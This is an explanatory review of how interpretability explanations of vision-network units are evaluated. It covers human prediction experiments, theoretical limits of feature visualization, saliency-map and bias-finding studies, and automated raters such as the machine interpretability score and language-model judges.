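- Photographs of birds share things that a good visualization leaves out, such as the sky, and this makes them more similar to each other than to the visualization. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in low-level features but expect object parts to match. Their measure covers whole layers, so it doesn't isolate the units that matter most for the class.
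- They tested output units in one network, whereas participants in the psychophysical experiments mostly predicted units inside networks.
- The check can't show that an explanation is good. Natural exemplars pass it automatically because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant.

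People still predicted this network's units well above chance from feature visualizations, even though the network seems to process these images quite differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why people predict better from natural exemplars.

### What the maximum leaves open

A better visualization method might pass this check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that any method based on maximizing activation has a more basic limit. At best, it reveals a function's minimum and maximum values and the inputs that produce them, and the function could still take almost any values on other inputs.

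Suppose a unit's activation depends on a single number, x, between 0 and 1. The visualization reveals that the minimum is 0, at x = 0, and the maximum is 1, at x = 1. At least two functions fit this:

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there.

At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Someone with only the visualization must make the same prediction for both functions, so they will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. They could do just as well without any insight by always predicting 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5.

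The general theorem covers every rule for turning a visualization into predictions. For any function in certain broad classes, including neural networks, there is another function with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This remains true if the function can only rise or only fall. No rule is guaranteed to answer even the simpler question of whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

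### Why people can still score above chance

Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem is compatible with people's scores in the experiments, despite the apparent conflict. First, the experiments were easier than the problem in the theorem, because the query images came from opposite extremes. Second, the theorem allows a particular person to be right about a particular unit. It only implies that the same person would be wrong about some other function with the same visualization, and nobody can tell in advance which of the two functions they are looking at.

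They add that anyone who scores above chance on one function must score below chance on another. The theorem guarantees only an error at some input, but if the function can be anything, a below-chance case is easy to construct by keeping the two extremes and reversing the order of all the photographs in between.

The existence of such functions does not show how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, and prediction experiments can help to answer it. In the first laboratory experiment, people scored 82% on a mostly random sample of units. This is good evidence that people's guesses are right for most of GoogLeNet's units, at least for extreme photographs. It is weaker evidence about other networks and no evidence about a network that someone has altered to mislead people.

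The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with human scores for 84 GoogLeNet units from the 2023 study. They started with strongly activating photographs, optimized them further, and measured how sharply the optimization path turned between steps. Units whose paths turned less at the start tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). A second measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

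### Are single units the right things to explain?

Even a perfect explanation of a unit might reveal little about the network. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visualizations encourage people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined role in the task, and that its behaviour represents the network's. A prediction score tests only the first of these assumptions.

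Suppose a network represents fur with strength s and wheels with strength t, using two units whose activations are s + t and s − t. A person could learn that the first unit responds to "fur or wheels" and the second to "fur without wheels", and predict both units' activations well. But a later layer can add the two activations to get 2s, or subtract them to get 2t, and so use fur and wheels separately, which neither description suggests.

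The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that meaningful information might lie in combinations of units. Borowski and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Morcos and others, which suggested that easily understood units are less important to a network. If so, researchers who choose units for their high scores could miss the parts that matter most.

There are still good reasons to study single units. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this work to early neuroscience, in which researchers learned about vision by recording from individual cells, and describe units as a natural starting point for finding larger circuits. They say they measure only "one form of mechanistic interpretability".

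Researchers can use the forced-choice task with any number calculated from a network's activations, not just the activation of a single unit. They could ask people to predict an SAE feature or a weighted sum of channels, for example. But people might be able to predict a combination that later layers ignore. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe the effect on the output, as in the 2024 comparison of single neurons with distributed features.

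A low score is ambiguous because the unit may respond to several unrelated things, the references may be poor, or the participants may have missed a pattern that other people would see. It is more accurate to treat the score as a property of the unit, the explanation and the audience together than as a property of the unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, because the same unit can have different scores with natural exemplars and feature visualizations.

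### Predicting an AI's decisions and using its advice

Researchers also need to test whether explanations that help people predict an AI's output are useful. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a more realistic one. Both used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgements with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

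In the prediction task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, which is worse than the 75% they would have scored by ignoring the explanations and always assuming that the AI would be correct.

In the realistic task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer, and 65 saw both the answer and an explanation:

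| Condition | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI's answer only | 68% |
| AI's answer with an explanation | 74% |
| Similar meals, when the AI was right | 78% |
| Ingredients, when the AI was right | 81% |
| Similar meals, when the AI was wrong | 63% |
| Ingredients, when the AI was wrong | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people did 15 percentage points better if they saw similar meals than if they saw ingredients. The prediction task did not show this difference. Even on the items where the AI's explanation was wrong, participants in that task scored 40% with similar meals and 41% with ingredients.

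People's preferences also changed between the tasks. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the realistic task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although it made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the contrast, because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making their own decision can accept the AI's advice without studying it. In a study that fits this account, 11 people did the realistic task while describing their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

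The evidence on accuracy is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Overall, the two explanations were equally good in the prediction task and did not differ significantly in the realistic task. The 15-point difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, which happened three times per person for each kind of explanation. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

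The attention problem may also be smaller for explanations of units, because a researcher who looks at a unit's reference images has usually decided to study that unit. Their situation is therefore closer to the prediction task. The findings apply more directly to tools that show explanations to people who are busy with another task.

### Helping people predict a model in three settings

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations in the form of saliency maps help people learn rules that they can apply to new images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a model's final decisions, then predicted its decisions for seven new images. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests.

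The researchers hid the maps during the tests because a map might encode the model's decision, and people could then read off the answer without understanding the model. Unit-prediction experiments avoid this problem by using the same reference images whichever query image is correct.

The study recruited 1,150 people and kept about 240 for each of three settings, with 30 people in each of eight conditions. Six conditions used different kinds of saliency map. One had no explanation, and another used a map of what stands out in the image, calculated without the model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three tests:

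| Setting | No explanation | Best saliency method | Methods significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relied on the background | 62% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 75% | 85% | 3 of 6 |
| Two species of fox, with half of the model's answers wrong | 60% | 60% | 0 of 6 |

The first setting represents finding a bias, the second learning an unfamiliar strategy from a model, and the third understanding a model's mistakes. Saliency maps helped in the first two but not in the third. With 30 people giving 21 answers each, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is at least 5 points. The fox result therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it makes a benefit as large as the one for huskies and wolves very unlikely.

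The best method also depended on the setting. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, was the most helpful for huskies and wolves but not significantly better than no explanation for leaves. Saliency, one of the simplest methods, had the opposite pattern. A score from one setting is therefore a poor guide to which method will help in another, even when the task in both is prediction.

Colin and colleagues compared these results with a standard automated measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels that a map marks as important and checks how far the model's score for the class drops. Maps that did better on this measure did not help people more, and there were signs that they helped less. That negative trend is uncertain because there were only six methods per setting, and critics of the measure object that its results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The comparison still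 gives researchers a reason to measure faithfulness and intelligibility separately.

Saliency maps may have failed with foxes because a map can show that a model used the ears, for example, but not whether their shape or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Reference images for a unit might show more about what matters, but this study did not test them.

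Its measure of usefulness was still a prediction score. Participants who learned to predict the biased model did not have to describe the bias or decide whether to use the model.

### Finding a model's biases

Sixt and colleagues came closer to practical use by asking people which attributes a model relied on. They generated the pictures of cartoon animals themselves, so they could change one attribute at a time and see how the model's output changed. Leg position affected the output most, followed by the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

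Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant, so guessing would give 50%:

| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of images sorted by the model's output | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

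Sixt and colleagues made the counterfactual images with a network that can run in reverse. They changed its internal features in the direction that altered its decision, then converted the result back into an image. The explanations were therefore faithful by design, but they still misled some people. The backgrounds changed very slightly along with the relevant attributes, which led 12 participants to conclude that the background mattered.

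In these three studies, the concepts come closest to explanations of units. Each was a pattern of activity within one layer, and participants saw example images with the relevant regions highlighted. People who used the concepts scored well below chance, so the concepts misled them. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently, but when an animal was highlighted, the relevant attribute could be its colour, its shape or its legs.

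The concepts may also have contained little useful information. Their correlations with the model's output were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even someone who understood them perfectly might not have found the biases. Sixt and colleagues did not ask participants to predict when a concept would be active, so readers can't tell whether participants failed to understand the concepts or understood them but drew the wrong conclusions about the model.

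In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so finding a bias doesn't always lead people to reject a model.

The three studies show that good prediction doesn't guarantee usefulness. They don't show how closely the two are related for explanations of units, because none of them measured both prediction and practical success with natural exemplars or feature visualizations of units. A direct test would have people predict how a set of units respond, then use the same reference images to find a bias that the researchers had planted in the network.

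### The case for prediction

Prediction is still one of the best tests available because it tests a falsifiable claim. Even Geirhos and colleagues, who criticize feature visualization on theoretical grounds, use prediction as their standard. They define understanding a function as being able to make meaningful predictions about it, then show that visualizations can't guarantee this.

Colin and colleagues similarly argue that people regard a simple model, such as a linear classifier, as understandable because they can work out what it will do with a new input. A person's claim to understand a unit is doubtful if they can't tell which of two very different photographs activates it more. Testing predictions also guards against confirmation bias, because liking an explanation doesn't make a person's answers more accurate.

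The test also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation. They can show one group heat maps, another synthetic images and a third written descriptions, then ask every group the same questions about the same images.

Failure on extreme images is the most damaging result for an explanation. If participants fail when a control shows that the task is possible, the references don't give them a working understanding of the unit. The references could still be faithful, as a full list of parameters would be, and could suggest ideas to test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis.

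Practical tasks can't simply replace prediction, because their failures are hard to diagnose. In Sixt and colleagues' study, a prediction test of the concepts would have helped show whether the explanation was unreadable or uninformative. Practical studies are also expensive, and Buçinca and colleagues call for cheaper tests that reliably predict the results of realistic ones. Unit prediction could become such a test, but researchers would first have to show that its scores correlate with practical success.

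The table applies to experiments where people scored clearly above a control without references, the units were a random sample from a network, and the queries were extreme photographs.

| Claim | Does the score support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People like the participants can use the references to tell such photographs apart | Yes | None |
| One explanation helps more than another in this task | Yes, if both were tested on the same units and queries | None |
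| People can predict the units across their whole range | Only with further evidence | Queries from all levels of activation |
| People know what causes the activation | Only with further evidence | Queries that separate the cause from things that accompany it |
| The explanation helps people find biases or make decisions | Only with further evidence | An experiment with that practical task |
| The references show how the network computes the activation | No | Analysis of the network's internal processing |
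| The units are important to the network, or the right parts to explain | No | Interventions on the units, and comparisons with distributed features |
| The network has no hidden behaviour on other inputs | No | Tests on those inputs and inspection of the network itself |

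## Can better sampling or automated raters replace large panels?

Researchers can afford to test only a sample of a model's units on people. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 responses and cost about US$25,000. Their comparison of nine models cost roughly US$4.70 for each unit and type of explanation. Researchers have since tried to get more information from each human response or to replace human raters with a model.

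### Choosing which images people label

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested written explanations of neurons, such as "ground beetle". Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 photographs at a time and selected the ones that contained the concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations:

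ρ = average of āᵢ × c̄ᵢ over all images.

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise. The bars mean that both are standardized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The workers only find the concept, and the researchers check whether its presence tracks the activation. Because the workers never predict an activation, the result measures how well the text fits the neuron across all images, not how well people can use the text.

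Each label cost 0.4 cents. Having three workers label each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost 600 dollars for a single explanation of a single neuron. A small random sample is cheaper but rarely contains the concept. Each ImageNet class has only 50 of these photographs, so a random sample of 90 has about a 9% chance of including any from a given class.

Importance sampling gives informative images a higher chance of selection. If there are N images, and the researcher draws image i with probability qᵢ instead of 1/N, the estimate from n draws is

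ρ̂ = (1/n) × sum of [(1/N)/qᵢ] × āᵢ × c̄ᵢ.

The factor in square brackets gives less weight to images that the researcher was more likely to draw. The weighted estimate of a mean has the same average as the estimate from uniform sampling, but it can vary much less.

Suppose there are 1,000 images. The product āc̄ is 30 for ten of them and 0 for the rest, so the true average is 0.3. With 20 uniform draws, the researcher misses all ten about 82% of the time and gets an estimate of 0. Now suppose half of the draws go to those ten images, so each has a probability of 0.05 on any draw. Each is then weighted by 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 and adds 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 to the sum whenever it is drawn. This happens in about ten of the 20 draws, so the estimate is about 6/20 = 0.3. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.07. Uniform sampling would need about 100 times as many draws to be that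 precise.

The best probabilities are proportional to the size of āc̄, but c is unknown until people have labelled the images, so Oikarinen and colleagues estimated c with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They added a small constant so that every image could be selected.

A poor guide makes the method less reliable. If the guide in the example misses two of the ten images, the researcher will draw neither of them about 98% of the time and get an estimate near 0.24. The other 2% of the time, the estimate will be about 3.2. The long-run average is still right, but nearly every study will give an estimate that is too low.

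In a simulation with ImageNet's own labels and a test with real workers, SigLIP-guided sampling matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with around 30 times fewer labels. The test with workers used five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. SigLIP probably recognizes such concepts well, so the reduction could be smaller for subtle or technical explanations. Sampling by the neuron's activation alone required more labels than SigLIP-guided sampling, but still far fewer than uniform sampling.

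### Combining noisy answers

The workers mislabelled about 13% of images. If they labelled all 50,000 photographs for a concept that appears in 50 of them, they would mark about 43 correctly and about 6,500 wrongly. Researchers usually average several answers or take a majority vote to handle such errors, but neither method accounts for how rare the concept is.

Bayes' rule does. Let π be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, η the workers' error rate, and y the number of workers out of m who say the concept is present. Then

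P(present) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀),

where L₁ = (1 − η)^y × η^(m − y) is the probability of these answers if the concept is present, and L₀ = η^y × (1 − η)^(m − y) is their probability if it is absent. Oikarinen and colleagues tried two values for π, a fixed 1% for every image and SigLIP's own estimate for that image, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With two workers and an error rate of 13%, the formula gives:

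| Workers' answers | Fixed prior of 1% | SigLIP prior of 99.9% | SigLIP prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 31% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| They disagree | 1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Both say absent | 0.02% | 96% | 0.002% |

When the workers disagree, their answers cancel and the result is SigLIP's estimate. A very confident estimate from SigLIP outweighs even two workers who agree.

The SigLIP prior reached the same accuracy as the other methods at about a fifth of the cost. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote. The saving therefore comes from adding information from SigLIP, and human raters contribute less to the result than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. Oikarinen and colleagues call the method a hybrid evaluation and also report results with the fixed prior.

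### Five explanation methods for 720 dollars

For the main study, two workers labelled each of 90 images per explanation, at a cost of 72 cents per explanation. The study covered five explanation methods and 100 random neurons from each of two networks, so the 1,000 explanations cost 720 dollars in total. Oikarinen and colleagues say the study would otherwise have cost 108,000 dollars, which is 720 dollars multiplied by the savings factors of 30 and 5. Nobody tested the combined saving on the 1,000 explanations.

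All five methods produce text. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, looks for the concept that best fits the neuron's whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to concepts with an image-text model, and INVERT chooses among the dataset's category labels. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models, and MAIA can also run its own experiments on the neuron. The table gives the average correlations:

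| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, fixed prior | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

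Linear Explanations came first in every column, but it used SigLIP to choose its concepts, and SigLIP also helped to select the test images and judge the answers. With the fixed prior, SigLIP no longer helps to judge the answers, and the lead over the runner-up is only 0.02 to 0.03. The standard errors are 0.011 to 0.018, so neither network alone gives strong evidence of a lead. Comparing the methods neuron by neuron might be more precise.

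Oikarinen and colleagues also scored the methods with SigLIP alone and say that the order stayed the same with people. This is true for the vision transformer, but for ResNet-50 with the fixed prior, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second.

The method saves labels but doesn't reduce the number of neurons a study needs. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of correlations across neurons was about 0.11, while the expected error in a single neuron's correlation was about 16% with the fixed prior, or roughly 0.03.

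### The machine interpretability score

Replacing people entirely requires a model that predicts which units people find easy or hard. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues published the responses they collected from people, partly to help researchers build such a model, and tested two simple predictors. They expected units to be easier if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if few images activated them. Neither property was meaningfully related to people's scores.

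Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), had more success by imitating the task. They used DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do, and calculated the machine interpretability score as follows:

1. Calculate each query image's average similarity to the nine maximally activating references and to the nine minimally activating ones.
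2. Subtract the second average from the first. Call the result Δ₊ for the correct query image and Δ₋ for the other one.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16)).
4. Average p over 20 trials for the unit.

Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.60 to the maximal references and 0.35 to the minimal ones, so Δ₊ is 0.25. If the other image has similarities of 0.38 and 0.45, Δ₋ is −0.07. The difference is 0.32, and p is 0.88. (The paper's formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which can't exceed 1, so p could then never rise above about 0.66. The published scores go up to 0.99, which fits division.)

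The researchers fitted only the constant 0.16 to human scores, using 5% of the units. Across all 767 units from the 2023 study, the machine and human scores correlated at 0.80. Because the human scores are noisy, with about 30 responses per unit, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82.

Averaging the scores within each of 14 experimental conditions raised the correlation to 0.98. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did equally well on these averages, even though their correlations for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. The 14 conditions also include extra settings for two of the nine models, probably the trials with less extreme queries. Human scores fell sharply in those trials, and a wide range of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation for individual units is therefore the better test of an automated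 rater.

The researchers then made predictions before collecting new human data. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 Mechanical Turk workers, people did best on the units with high machine scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on random units. The correlation across the new units was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes makes this figure higher than it would be for a random sample.

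This is the strongest validation of any automated rater discussed here, because the predictions could have failed. It supports using the score to find very easy and very hard units in these two networks, but it is weaker evidence that the score can rank units of intermediate difficulty.

### Seventy million units

The score made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 vision models in about 1,000 GPU hours. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing them with people would cost more than a billion dollars. At $4.70 per unit, it would cost about $330 million, which is also unrealistic.

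Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54), whereas the human study of nine models found no clear relationship when it used natural exemplars. Deeper layers tended to score higher, except at the two ends of the network. Wider layers also tended to score higher. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

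With so many units there is almost no sampling error, but any systematic error in DreamSim remains. Human participants have judged units from only nine of the models. DreamSim is built from vision models, so it might score higher on units from networks whose internal features resemble its own. A bias of a few points between types of network could account for much of an 11-point range. A human study of perhaps ten models from across the ranking would show whether the decline with accuracy is real.

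### Language models as participants

Researchers already routinely use automated raters for language models. In simulation scoring, a model reads an explanation and predicts a unit's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people often test mostly on strongly activating texts to save money, which biases the score. Its approach includes cheaper yes-or-no questions, which cut the cost by a factor of about 150, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

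*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on almost the same task as human participants. The model received two photographs and an explanation of an SAE feature, and had to name the photograph that activated the feature more. The explanation was either a sentence or a set of images. Some sets included reconstructions, which show how a photograph would look if the feature were weaker or stronger.

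The researchers tested features from two vision models on four datasets (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet). For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they used 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair were more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but one activated the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. A vague idea of what a feature responds to is therefore less likely to succeed than in most of the human experiments.

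| Explanation | Average accuracy | Range over the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 63.6% | 59.0–74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.8% | 61.0–74.7% |
| Strongly activating images and reconstructions | 67.5% | 63.8–72.3% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 71.7% | 67.9–76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.7% | 69.2–76.2% |

Adding weakly activating images to the strongly activating ones improved performance by about 5 points. Adding reconstructions as well gained 1 more point on average and helped in seven of the eight combinations, so they probably contain a little extra information. In a smaller test, reconstructions no longer helped when the model first had to describe what it saw in all three kinds of image in a single sentence.

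The scores also depend on details that the paper doesn't explain. Two smaller runs each used 200 features from the same bird dataset and vision model. With strongly activating images alone, accuracy was 70.6% in one run and 63.4% in the other. That gap is larger than most of the differences between explanations.

Gu and colleagues report no human validation. They argue that many of these features are hard for people to describe, which is a reason to use another kind of test but doesn't show that the model's answers resemble people's. They also report no condition without an explanation, so some of the accuracy above 50% could come from the photographs alone. The results can be used to compare how much information GPT-5.6-Terra gets from each explanation, but they don't show that people would get 73% right or benefit from the same explanations.

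*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used four human raters and two AI models to score synthetic images of 100 SAE features for clarity. All six gave the highest scores to the same one of three methods. But two AI models choosing at random would both match the human choice one time in nine, and clarity ratings don't test prediction.

### Where automated raters can go wrong

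An automated rater may find the answer without using the explanation, just as a person might. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, most of the activating texts had the token with the strongest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for chance.

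Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The rule's score depends partly on that reconstruction, but another rule, which only counted the marks, scored 0.969 without relying on the least certain part of the reconstruction. The language models may not have used either shortcut. They rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, and Chen found no proof that the problem changes which features score best. Still, because these shortcuts exist, a score of 0.84 on such data is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

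Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the explanation. Researchers can also shuffle the explanations so that each feature gets another feature's description. On texts without the position cue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. This control requires very few resources and would suit Gu and colleagues' benchmark too.

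An automated rater may also share the explainer's mistakes. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions that it later judged. If it tends to call a certain texture "feathers", it could use that word in a description, apply it to the same texture in the test images, and answer correctly. A person given the same description would look for real feathers. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may often make the same ones.

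Some raters know things that the intended audience doesn't. A large model may recognize hundreds of bird species and be able to use a description that means nothing to most people. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this gap in knowledge for their workers by telling them to search the web for unfamiliar terms. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its computed measures of clarity often outperformed the human participants, and suggests that they can be more reliable. That helps in detecting whether examples share a concept, but a rater that outperforms people will overestimate how well people understand a unit.

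Automated scores can also depend on arbitrary settings. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the source of the texts and the draw of examples affect scores more than the SAE's design does. If researchers score two SAEs with different set-ups, any difference in the scores may therefore come from the set-ups.

The risk is greatest when researchers optimize a network for the score. Optimization could raise the machine interpretability score by filling the network's layers with colour detectors, which are easy to match but explain little about how the network recognizes objects. Even an untrained network scores above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimization could produce networks with high scores that people still can't understand. In their human experiment, the units with the highest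 machine scores were easy for people, which is reassuring about mild optimization. But they only selected from existing units, and training a network directly on the score would create far more opportunity to exploit DreamSim's errors.

### The human sample that is still needed

None of these studies establishes how many human responses an automated rater needs in general. Fitting the machine interpretability score took only roughly 1,150 responses, covering about 38 units (5% of 767). Checking the score took far more, and the number needed depends on what researchers want to use it for.

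Researchers could test a rater on a new kind of unit, such as SAE features, by repeating the 2023 design with 84 random units, which would cost about 400 dollars at 2023 prices. If the measured correlation with human scores were 0.80, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.71 to 0.87. With 40 units, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.89, which is too wide to tell a mediocre rater from an excellent one.

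Researchers need more responses per unit to show that a new rater is better than the machine interpretability score, because the existing score is already close to the noise ceiling. If true unit scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 responses per unit give a ceiling of 0.82, the same as the published estimate. With 120 responses per unit, the ceiling would be 0.94.

Researchers who only want a model's average score can combine human and automated raters. They score every unit automatically, test a random sample of units on people, and use the sample to correct the automated average. If human and automated scores have a correlation of r, people need to judge only about 1 − r² as many units for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.80 that is 36%, or 31 units per model instead of 86. At 0.50 it is still 65 units. The correlation within a single model may be lower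 than the 0.80 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across nine models, so a pilot should measure it first. The correction also removes most of the automated rater's systematic error, which scoring more units automatically can't do.

The human data used to check an automated rater has to match the rater's intended use. If researchers have checked the rater only on photographs that produce extreme activations, they need new human data before they apply it to moderate activations. They also need new data when they switch from images to text or from lay people to experts. Both people and the rater should do some trials without explanations or with shuffled ones. If researchers have used the rater's score to train or select a network, they should test people on units from the finished network, because the earlier human data came from units that weren't optimized to score well.
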